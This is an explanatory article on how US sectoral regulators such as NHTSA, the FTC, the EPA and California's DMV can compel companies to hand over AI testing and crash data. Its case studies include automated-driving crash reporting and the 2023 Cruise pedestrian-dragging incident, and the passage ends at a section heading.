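# Sectoral regulators' existing power to demand AI testing data

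## How an agency can compel a company to hand over data about its AI

A sectoral regulator is a government agency whose authority covers one industry, product type or activity, such as vehicles, medical devices or banks. The United States has no single federal regulator for artificial intelligence (AI), but several sectoral regulators can make companies report on the AI used in their industry, and some can keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it. Congress wrote most of the laws behind these powers decades ago to address problems such as car defects and unsound loans, and agencies now apply them to driving software and credit models.

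These powers matter because companies keep much of the evidence about their AI to themselves. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that firms usually treat their algorithms, datasets and internal decisions as trade secrets. Without investigative powers, the government would have to rely on outside sources such as whistleblowers, who risk their careers by speaking.

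### Where the power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), the general law on how agencies operate, no agency may demand a report, inspect a business or take any other investigative step "except as authorized by law". An official who wants a company's test results must therefore be able to point to a provision that covers the request. *Major questions about the Major Questions Doctrine* (Somin, 2022) draws the same principle from a January 2022 Supreme Court ruling on workplace vaccine-or-test requirements: the federal workplace safety agency had only the authority that Congress provided.

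Sectoral statutes generally attach an agency's powers to a thing or an institution rather than to a technology. In vehicle law, Section 30166 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Transportation, acting through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gather information from companies. Officials may inspect and copy any record related to the vehicle safety chapter, enter premises where a company makes vehicles, and impound a crashed vehicle for up to 72 hours. The section does not mention AI, but it covers driving software because the software is part of a vehicle. Banking law attaches powers to the institution, so a supervisor can examine any kind of model that a bank relies on.

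As a result, each agency has authority over only some uses of AI. Sharma and Rozenshtein give the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but has none over AI in health care or finance.

The vehicle statute lets the Secretary order "any person", not only a carmaker, to file reports or answer specific questions. The order must help to carry out the vehicle safety chapter. On that wording, a software supplier could receive an order about how its model behaves in a car, but hardly one about how the same model writes legal contracts.

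No full official list of these powers seems to exist. In 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to identify their statutory authority over AI, including any authority to collect AI-related information from the companies they regulate. In 2024 Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues reported in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that only the Department of Health and Human Services appeared to have answered in detail.

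### Four kinds of power

An agency can get data out of a company in four main ways:

- Refusing market entry until the company supplies evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep certain medical devices that use machine learning off the market until it has reviewed data on how they perform.
- Ordering reports. NHTSA's Standing General Order obliges named companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation.
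- Examining an institution. A bank supervisor's staff can read a bank's files on its lending model without suspecting any wrongdoing.
- Investigating a suspected breach. NHTSA can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, to a carmaker whose vehicles it believes to be defective.

An agency's leverage depends on whether it is approving a product, investigating a company or conducting routine examinations. A company seeking approval loses sales with every week of delay, so the agency can keep asking for data until it is satisfied. An investigator has less leverage, because the agency needs some reason to look and must then work out which records to request. An examiner has standing access and can find problems that nobody has reported.

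An agency can issue a reporting order without accusing a company of wrongdoing. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their consumer chatbots on children and teenagers. It acted under section 6(b) of its statute, which allows broad studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose. The FTC is not a sectoral regulator, because it polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy, but its order is a good example of this power.

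### Existing records and new tests

The power to obtain records is different from the power to make a company run a test. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) shows how much a demand for records can cover. Each company had to describe how it had trained, tested and red-teamed its chatbot before release (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). It also had to list the harms it had looked for, the metrics and thresholds it had applied, any safeguards it had considered and rejected, and the job title of whoever approved the release.

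A company had to draw all of this from information in its "possession, custody, or control". If it could not answer a question, it had 14 days to tell the FTC's staff and name whoever held the information. If a company had never tested how its chatbot responds to a teenager who talks about self-harm, it could truthfully reply that it had no results, and a duty to report what it held would not require it to run the tests.

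The boundary is slightly blurred. The FTC also wanted monthly figures for the median, 75th and 95th percentile of daily chat sessions per user, by age group, which a company may never have calculated before. Still, calculating a statistic from existing logs is much less of a burden than designing and running an experiment.

Congress wrote a similar limit into part of vehicle law. Carmakers must send NHTSA "early warning" data, such as injury claims and recalls, that might reveal a defect, but the rules may not require them to keep or submit records about information they do not have. Section 30166 as a whole gives NHTSA wide access to records and answers, but no express power to order a new test.

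U.S. chemicals law (15 U.S.C. § 2603) lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies carry out tests that nobody has yet done. Under one of several routes, the EPA must first find that a substance may present an unreasonable risk, that too little information exists to judge its effects, and that testing is necessary to fill the gap. It must then prescribe the test methods, taking account of their relative cost and of whether laboratories and staff are available. It normally has to start with screening tests and use the results to decide whether more advanced ones are necessary.

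In October 2024 the EPA used this power on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate, a "forever chemical" that manufacturers use in plastics and textiles. It ordered five companies, including Chemours and Daikin America, to run tests or supply existing studies that the agency had missed and that would meet the same requirements. Nearly all the first-round results were due within a year. The EPA based its risk finding partly on summaries of earlier rodent studies, so even with this power it needed some evidence before it could demand more. It also described drafting such orders as complex and resource-intensive, with experts from across the agency deciding which tests to require.

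An agency that controls market entry can get companies to run new tests even if it has no power to order them. If the FDA will not let a device onto the market without performance data, a maker that has no data must produce some or give up selling the device.

### Testing data and incident data

Testing data are the results of tests of an AI system, together with the methods and datasets used in those tests. Incident data are reports of harm or malfunction in real use, such as crash reports. An agency may be able to demand one but not the other.

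Vehicle law tends to require reports of incidents. A manufacturer must tell NHTSA about every death or serious injury that it has actual notice of and that is alleged or proved to result from a possible defect. These reports are valuable because they describe real-world events, but they arrive after someone has been hurt. They are also hard to interpret alone, because a crash count doesn't distinguish a system that crashed ten times in ten million miles from one that crashed ten times in ten thousand.

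Testing data can exist before release and cover dangers that have not yet injured anyone, but the tester, often the company itself, chooses the conditions. A driving system may do well on a dry test track and badly at a flooded junction that no one thought to include. An agency that also holds incident data can check whether the tests predicted the incidents. The FTC sought both the chatbot companies' assessments from before release and dated records of individual harmful outputs afterwards.

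### Statutes, rules, orders and guidance

A demand's legal form determines how firmly it binds a company. A statute is a law that Congress has enacted. Agencies issue the other forms, and the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2020) contains the standard definitions of two of them.

A rule, or regulation, is an agency statement with "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Agencies usually make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting public comments and responding to them before issuing a final text. An order is an agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking. This includes licensing, so a decision to approve a single product is an order. Agencies also use "order" for a demand that particular companies file information, as the FTC did with the chatbot makers. They can usually issue such a demand without the long comment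 process that precedes a rule.

Supervisory guidance states what an agency regards as sound practice, and it binds nobody outside the agency. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2021), which supervises national banks, confirmed in a rule about its own conduct that guidance lacks the force of law and that the agency does not take enforcement action or criticize a bank for failing to follow it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, adopted a parallel rule stating that guidance creates no "binding legal obligations for the public".

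A bank cannot refuse to show an examiner its files on a model on the ground that guidance is optional, because the examiner's right to see them does not come from guidance. But guidance may be the only source of standards for what those files should contain.

### Five questions to ask of any such power

Two agencies with authority to "require data" may learn very different amounts, depending on the answers to five questions.

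1. Whom does the power cover? It may reach only the maker of a product, or also its suppliers and users. The FTC's order went to seven companies. The rest of the chatbot industry had nothing to file.

2. What must the company produce? The possibilities run from a short incident form, through existing test records, to the results of tests that the agency has prescribed in detail.

3. When must the company produce it? Evidence that arrives before a product goes on sale can prevent harm, while a report filed after an accident can at best prevent the next one. Deadlines vary too. The FTC gave the chatbot companies 45 days, against the EPA's year for laboratory work.

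4. What follows a refusal? Where an agency controls market entry, it can simply withhold approval. Otherwise it often has to go to court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge first decides whether the demand is lawful, then orders the company to comply, and can punish continued defiance as contempt. NHTSA's orders and subpoenas work in much the same way. Some powers have less behind them: in a report on administrative subpoenas, the Department of Justice put certain statutes in a category with no identified enforcement mechanism at all.

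5. Who may see the result? The EPA must open test results to anyone who wishes to examine them, subject to protection for confidential business information. The FTC undertook to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing, in most circumstances, a submission marked confidential. Early-warning data from carmakers generally stay closed unless the Secretary decides that disclosure would help with defect findings and recalls.

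### Why frontier models are a hard case

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and was not built for one industry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies that make frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly sell access to a general capability. If a customer builds that capability into a car or a diagnostic tool, a sectoral regulator has a product within its remit. Until then, there may be no vehicle, device or bank for the regulator's powers to cover.

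The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memorandum, concludes that the US government could not fully track and license the creation and release of such models without new legislation. The authorities it ranks as most promising for a partial system include the Defense Production Act and export controls, which are national-security powers that no sectoral regulator holds. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report red-teaming results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

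Licensing goes much further than obtaining test results, however, and an agency with power over a product can sometimes use it to get information about the model inside. The FTC's order on companion chatbots went to companies including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, all of which develop their own models. A company that had developed the model behind its chatbot had to describe the data the model was built on and how the company had tested and red-teamed it. A company that used someone else's model had to identify the developer and produce the contract.

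A bank or device maker that builds on another firm's frontier model may hold only the test results that the developer has agreed to share. The FTC could send an order directly to the developer because its remit is economy-wide, but a sectoral regulator can do so only if its statute extends to suppliers.

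## Federal crash reports for automated driving

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order on crashes involving driving automation in June 2021. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) described the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. The version now in force, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

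NHTSA issued the order under Section 30166(g)(1)(A) of Title 49, which lets it demand reports or answers from "any person". The agency treats driving automation as "motor vehicle equipment", so a company that makes it must recall products with safety defects, just as a brake manufacturer must. NHTSA uses the crash reports to check whether companies are meeting that duty.

Companies must report crashes involving two kinds of automation, which NHTSA distinguishes using levels published by SAE, an engineering standards body. An automated driving system (ADS), which covers Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task under at least some conditions. Robotaxis have one, as do prototypes with a safety driver on board. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed together, but the human driver must stay fully engaged.

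### Who must report

Although the statute covers any person, a company has to file crash reports only if NHTSA has put it on the order's service list and served it with a copy. NHTSA's 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* count 106 named companies, including carmakers, truck makers, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, chip companies such as NVIDIA and Qualcomm, and developers of driving software such as Wayve. A start-up that puts a prototype on the road has no duty under the order until NHTSA adds it to the list, and private car owners have none.

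A listed company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, but need not report crashes it never hears of. Notice can come from the vehicle's own data link, a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a news story, and the company must report without waiting to verify the facts.

### Which crashes count

To be reportable, a crash must have happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States, and the automation must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. NHTSA defended the 30 seconds in its May 26 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), citing the time a handover takes and possible confusion over which mode the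 car is in.

A company may have to report a crash that its automated vehicle contributed to, even if the vehicle hit nothing. For example, a robotaxi contributes to a crash if it brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a lamp post.

The deadline depends on the result of the crash and the type of automation:

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, or a trip to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
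| Impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle involved | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away of any vehicle involved | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of next month | No report |
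| Other property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | No report |

Three examples show how the criteria work. In each, the automation was engaged, nobody needed hospital treatment, no air bag deployed, and no vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist.

- A robotaxi hits a parked van and damages its own wheel, so a truck tows it away. The operator learns of this on Thursday, March 5, and must report by Tuesday, March 10. These are calendar days, and the deadline does not move if it falls on a weekend.
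- A robotaxi scrapes another car and causes $1,500 of damage, but both vehicles drive away. If the operator learns of the crash on March 5, its report is due by April 15.
- A car with Level 2 driver assistance runs into a roadside barrier and a truck tows it away. The carmaker does not have to report the crash. Before June 2025 it would have had five days to do so.

In a report, the company identifies the vehicle and its automation, describes the road and the damage, and briefly narrates what happened. It must also state whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the maker designed the system. The company must update a five-day report by the middle of the following month if it receives materially new information on certain points, such as whether the system was engaged, but it doesn't have to seek out that information.

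### Confidentiality and penalties

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. For the narrative, a company must bracket the specific words it wants to withhold and send the agency a supporting argument. According to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the material then stays confidential until the chief counsel rules on the claim. Even a weak claim can therefore keep a narrative from the public until the ruling, although NHTSA staff can read the full text.

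Under the 2025 text, a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. The law requires annual adjustments to these amounts, so the current ceilings may be higher. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which can sue to compel an answer.

At the maximum daily rate, the penalty for a single missing report would take almost 14 years to reach the cap, while the penalties for a hundred missing reports would reach it in 50 days. A company that systematically fails to report therefore risks the largest penalties. But one bad report can also bring a penalty. The robotaxi company Cruise was penalized after it gave NHTSA an incomplete account of a 2023 crash.

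### How the order changed between 2021 and 2025

Before 2021, carmakers already sent NHTSA quarterly "early warning" reports, but these were of little use for finding faults in driving software. They included a fatal crash only if somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect, and they did not identify vehicles with automation. In its *Emergency Clearance Request* (2021), dated June 28, NHTSA asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for urgent permission to collect crash reports. It issued the original order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the next day.

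Steven Cliff, then NHTSA's acting head, expected the data to help the agency "quickly identify safety issues", according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reported that the order had 108 recipients and a 24-hour reporting deadline that was to last three years.

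Six weeks after the original order, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved the filings from a PDF form to a web portal without changing the reporting criteria. NHTSA's second amended order (2023) took effect in May 2023. When the Trump administration took office in 2025, some speculated that it would repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept the order but eased its requirements.

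The largest change in timing was to the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. Under the 2023 version, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update its report. It now has five days for the first report. NHTSA said the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available through weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a noteworthy crash.

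Robotaxi companies previously had to report every crash, however slight. By 2026, NHTSA had reviewed thousands of reports and considered "fender bender" crashes less likely to give it anything to act on. The new criteria filter out many crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA acknowledged that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stopped, for example by stopping in a bad place. It still receives a report if someone goes to hospital or an air bag deploys.

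The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. It dropped the monthly filing in which a company confirmed that it had no crashes to report. NHTSA estimates that the annual paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

Without the empty monthly filings, a company that had no crashes looks the same to NHTSA as one that failed to check. Previously, the company had to make a statement that NHTSA could later test. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticized the new exemptions and the lack of meaningful action on underreporting.

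### The 2026 renewal and the planned rule

An agency that wants to ask many companies the same questions also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. It must invite public comments, estimate how many hours the answers will take and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Nobody has to answer such a request if it lacks a valid OMB control number.

NHTSA issued its current crash reporting order on April 24, 2025, and it runs for three years, until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* gave an expiry date of April 2026, but it seems to have been describing the second amended order, which NHTSA signed three years before that, on April 5, 2023. The 2025 order replaced the second amended order before April 2026.

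OMB approves the collection for a separate term, most recently for three years on March 6, 2023. NHTSA has since published two notices titled *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The first, on March 4, sought an "extension" of a current approval, and the second, in May, sought "reinstatement" of a previous one. The change suggests that the approval lapsed in between, although the supporting statement still refers in places to an extension.

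A lapse would not cancel the order, but a company facing a penalty for missing a report during that time could argue that it had no duty to respond. Companies seem to have kept reporting, since the May 2026 version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* included data up to May 15.

NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, four of them from one person. Most supported extending the order for another three years, as did the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents state licensing officials. The agency rejected every proposed change to the reporting criteria. It said it was planning a rule to codify the order, and that the public might be able to raise larger questions about scope then. A rule would not expire every three years and could cover a whole class of companies without naming each one.

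### Reading the crash numbers

NHTSA expects 43 companies to file about 3,704 initial crash reports a year for Level 2 driver assistance, and 67 companies to file about 5,425 for automated driving systems (ADS). It expects 2,810 of the ADS reports to meet the five-day criteria. The agency found its Level 2 estimate consistent with the reports it had received since the 2025 changes.

The figures can't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than ordinary cars with driver assistance, though they might seem to. Companies must report even minor ADS crashes but only serious Level 2 ones, and they don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

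NHTSA refused in 2026 to add mileage to the reports. It said the order was an early-warning mechanism that was never meant to support an "apples-to-apples" scorecard, and that it can obtain mileage during a follow-up investigation. This is reasonable if the only purpose is to find individual crashes worth investigating, but anyone outside the agency who wants a crash rate has to find the mileage elsewhere.

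Counting the crashes is also difficult. Two companies may report the same crash if each has different information, and one company may file several versions of a report. NHTSA adds an identifier to link reports of the same incident, but the identifier may be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle's details incorrectly. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also labeled Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse.

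Uneven crash detection is probably the most serious problem. A robotaxi typically has many sensors and a fleet operator monitoring it, so the company learns of a crash quickly and in detail. A privately owned car may have no way to send crash data to its maker, which may hear about the crash from the owner weeks later or never. Among makers of Level 2 systems, the one with the best monitoring may therefore report the most crashes.

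In an example Consumer Reports (2026) drew from a federal crash investigation, Ford collected data from cars with BlueCruise to evaluate the system but had not designed its data programs to transmit crash information. The company learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when National Transportation Safety Board investigators contacted it.

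### Objections from consumer advocates and industry

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any carmaker with the technical means to monitor its vehicles to identify crashes and report them. At present, a company that collects driving data for product development but does not look for crashes can have fewer reports to file. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which it said already includes information from any source. That reply does not address the Ford cases, in which no information had reached the company.

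The group also objects to redacted narratives, arguing that details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. The issue came up again in November 2026, when *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly US crashes from the federal filings and questioned how much the public could learn from redacted records. Such records can show that someone died while the system was engaged, but may not show what the car did.

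The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main industry group, sees the definition of notice as too broad. It argued that the hours spent filing reports are the wrong measure of the burden, because a carmaker must first review every crash it hears about to decide whether the order applies. Between 2018 and 2022, carmakers submitted an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules. Many had nothing to do with automation, but carmakers would still have to check them. The Alliance said this work will grow because roughly half of new vehicles in model year 2025 were available with a common form of Level 2 assistance.

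The 19,208 hours NHTSA estimates would cost about $2.4 million a year in labor, or some $22,000 per company. The estimate is probably too low, as the Alliance argues, because it allows two hours for each report and does not separately count time spent ruling crashes out. But the Alliance gave no alternative total, and even several times $22,000 a year would be small for a large carmaker.

The Alliance asked NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting, shorten the engagement window to five seconds in line with European practice, and replace the order with a rule made through public comment. It also complained that the data lack context about mileage, but its recommended changes did not include supplying that context. NHTSA kept Level 2 in the order because those reports had informed many investigations. Without them, the agency would have relied more on complaints from drivers, who may not know whether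 the automation was on.

### From crash reports to test results

The order yields incident data. A company must report a crash that happens while it is testing a prototype on a public road, but not a failure on a private track or in simulation. It also does not have to disclose how it tested the software before release or what the results were.

Crash reports don't cover dangerous behavior that causes no collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a robotaxi blocked a fire engine for five minutes without crashing, NHTSA would have to learn about it from the fire department, the press or the company.

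To get more, the agency has to follow up. It can inspect the vehicle and the crash site, send the company a mandatory information request (a set of written questions under the same statute), or open a defect investigation that may end in a recall.

In October 2025, for example, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name. Drivers' complaints and crash reports, some filed under the Standing General Order, described cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. In December the agency sent Tesla an information request. In such requests, it routinely asks for complaints, crash records and lawsuits related to the suspected defect, and for an account of any tests, simulations or analyses the manufacturer has done or planned.

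This is testing data, but NHTSA gets it late and only in part, because the questions concern a single suspected defect.

NHTSA can also investigate whether a vehicle meets federal safety standards. Bode (2026) reported in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* that in September 2026 the agency was examining Tesla's Cybercab, an automated taxi operating in Austin. Carmakers certify their own compliance with these standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. A company whose driverless vehicle does not comply can seek an exemption, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had done that summer. Because such companies need an exemption, NHTSA has some of the leverage of a regulator that controls market entry, but only over unconventional vehicles.

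NHTSA may eventually set its own tests. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking on how to assess the safety performance of vehicles with ADS through tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It would begin with a request for public comment. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) also described work on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. If NHTSA adopts such standards, makers will need test evidence to certify that they comply, even if their vehicles have not crashed.

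### Software suppliers and general-purpose models

The order's definitions extend beyond companies that build cars. A "manufacturer" includes anyone "developing" motor vehicles or motor vehicle equipment, including prototypes. "Motor vehicle equipment" includes an ADS or Level 2 system and any component of one, "including software". The equipment may be installed on the vehicle or "used to control or operate" it, so a model that runs in a data center and sends driving decisions to the car could qualify.

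Suppose a carmaker licenses a general-purpose model from an AI developer. If the model interprets camera images and helps choose the car's path, it is a software component of the driving system. If it only answers passengers' questions about restaurants, it is not part of an ADS or Level 2 system, so the order does not apply to it. Nor does the order apply if engineers use the model to write code or invent traffic scenarios for simulation, because the model is then a tool and not part of the car.

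It is less clear whether the developer counts as a manufacturer. A company that adapts its model for driving is developing vehicle equipment in the ordinary sense. A company that sells general access to a model could argue that it makes no vehicle equipment, and that the carmaker created the equipment by building the model into a car. The service list offers limited guidance. It includes NVIDIA and Qualcomm, so NHTSA is willing to name suppliers whose technology has many other uses, but both also sell products designed for vehicles. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

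Even if NHTSA required a model developer to report crashes, it might receive little information. When several companies are responsible for a vehicle and its components, only one has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information. The carmaker would normally file, so the developer would not have to. If the developer did file, it would complete the same form, which covers the road, the damage and the injuries but has no section for the model's training or evaluation.

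Ordering the developer to answer specific questions about the model would be more useful. The statute covers "any person", so NHTSA could do this without first settling whether the developer is a manufacturer. The agency could ask what tests the developer had run on road scenes, which failures it had found and what it had told the carmaker. NHTSA probably could not demand results from tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, since they have little to do with vehicle safety.

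## California's driverless permits and the Cruise case

California, unlike NHTSA, decides in advance which driverless vehicles may use its public roads. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits and can suspend them. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

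### Three permits

The DMV's rules for vehicles without a driver took effect in April 2018. A company can hold three kinds of permit:

- A drivered testing permit, to test with a trained person at the wheel who can take over immediately.
- A driverless testing permit, to test with nobody in the driver's seat.
- A deployment permit, to sell or lease the vehicles, or to charge for rides or deliveries.

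By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a driver, six had received one to test without a driver, and three had received one to deploy driverless vehicles. These counts come from the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. A robotaxi company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which requires it to have a DMV permit first, according to San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA. Cars with Level 2 driver assistance need no permit, so the DMV receives no permit reports about them.

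The 2018 rules did not require a company to drive a set number of miles at one stage before applying for the next. On April 28, 2026, the state approved the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These now require a company to start with a safety driver and complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks.

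The 50,000-mile requirement for cars is low. Permit holders together logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Testing over 50,000 miles can expose frequent faults, but it is far too short to measure the risk of events as rare as fatal crashes.

### Disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies with testing permits reported their autonomous miles and disengagements to the DMV each year, with the reason for each disengagement. A disengagement occurred when the automation switched off because it had detected a failure, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For test vehicles with no one at the wheel, switching off the automation for safety reasons also counted.

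Anyone could rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement, but the ranking depended heavily on how each company tested. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets might report a disengagement every 20,000 miles, while one that tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt might report one every 1,000 miles. The downtown company would look 20 times worse, although it may have better software and more careful drivers. If regulators or investors judge companies on this figure, companies also have a reason to let their drivers wait longer before intervening.

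Companies made a similar argument to the DMV, saying that test drivers often disengage the automation for routine reasons that do not indicate a failure. The department agreed, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules concludes that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

Companies may have counted different events. The definition covered takeovers needed for safety, and each company had to judge which ones qualified. The DMV now describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

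The reports also left out commercial services, because a company with a deployment permit did not have to send the DMV disengagement or crash reports. Federal crash reporting still applied. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The DMV therefore received more information under its reporting rules about prototypes than about the cars the public was using.

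### What replaced them in 2026

The new rules end disengagement reporting and require several narrower kinds of data.

| Permit | Reports before 2026 | Reports under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Crashes, disengagements, miles | Crashes, system failures, hard braking, miles |
| Driverless testing | Crashes, disengagements, miles | Crashes, immobilizations, hard braking, miles |
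| Deployment | None required | Crashes, miles, and either immobilizations (Levels 4 and 5) or system failures (Level 3) |

A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving. The company reports it when a human takes over in response. Companies had pressed for this measure, which excludes many uninformative events but may also exclude some informative ones. For example, if the software is working normally but misjudges a pedestrian's path, and the test driver grabs the wheel, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

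An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. The company's report must state how long the vehicle was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV previously learned of such incidents from social media and the news. During a San Francisco power cut on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Some stops like these might still go unreported because, as worded, the definition excludes a car that starts moving again with advice from a remote assistant who doesn't drive it, even if it was stuck for 20 minutes.

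Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 meters per second, with a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration due to gravity) for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies can apply this test automatically using sensors, so they have less room for judgment than with disengagements.

A company must give the DMV the full crash report that it files with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. If NHTSA rescinds the order, California will continue to apply the June 2025 reporting requirements. Companies must also tell the DMV when they have no crashes to report, which NHTSA stopped requiring in 2025. Because companies report their mileage, the DMV can calculate crash rates that cannot be calculated from the federal data alone.

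An applicant for a driverless or deployment permit must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The description covers hardware and software failures, cybersecurity, operations and risks specific to machine learning. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

The safety case requirement is the closest California comes to demanding testing data beyond road results, but the DMV weakened it after industry comments. A company has to explain how its evidence supports the safety case but does not have to submit all of it, which the department said could be technical and voluminous. The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies update the safety case within ten business days of a material change. The department can still ask for more before it approves an application.

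### The 2023 crash and what Cruise disclosed

Cruise was in trouble with regulators before the crash. In August 2023, days after the CPUC let it expand to round-the-clock commercial service, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no lesser penalty, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

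On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company, the Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. It had not detected the woman beneath it and was trying to pull over.

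*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes Cruise's dealings with NHTSA. The morning after the crash, Cruise employees summarized it for NHTSA by videoconference without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included the dragging, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing.

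Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day. In the afternoon it filed its first written report, on a form that asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The report left out the dragging, as did a follow-up on October 11, and Cruise first described it in an update on November 3.

The dispute with California was also about the video. The DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise said it had meant to show regulators the whole 45-second video but had run into "internet connectivity issues", according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024).

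### The outside law firm's findings

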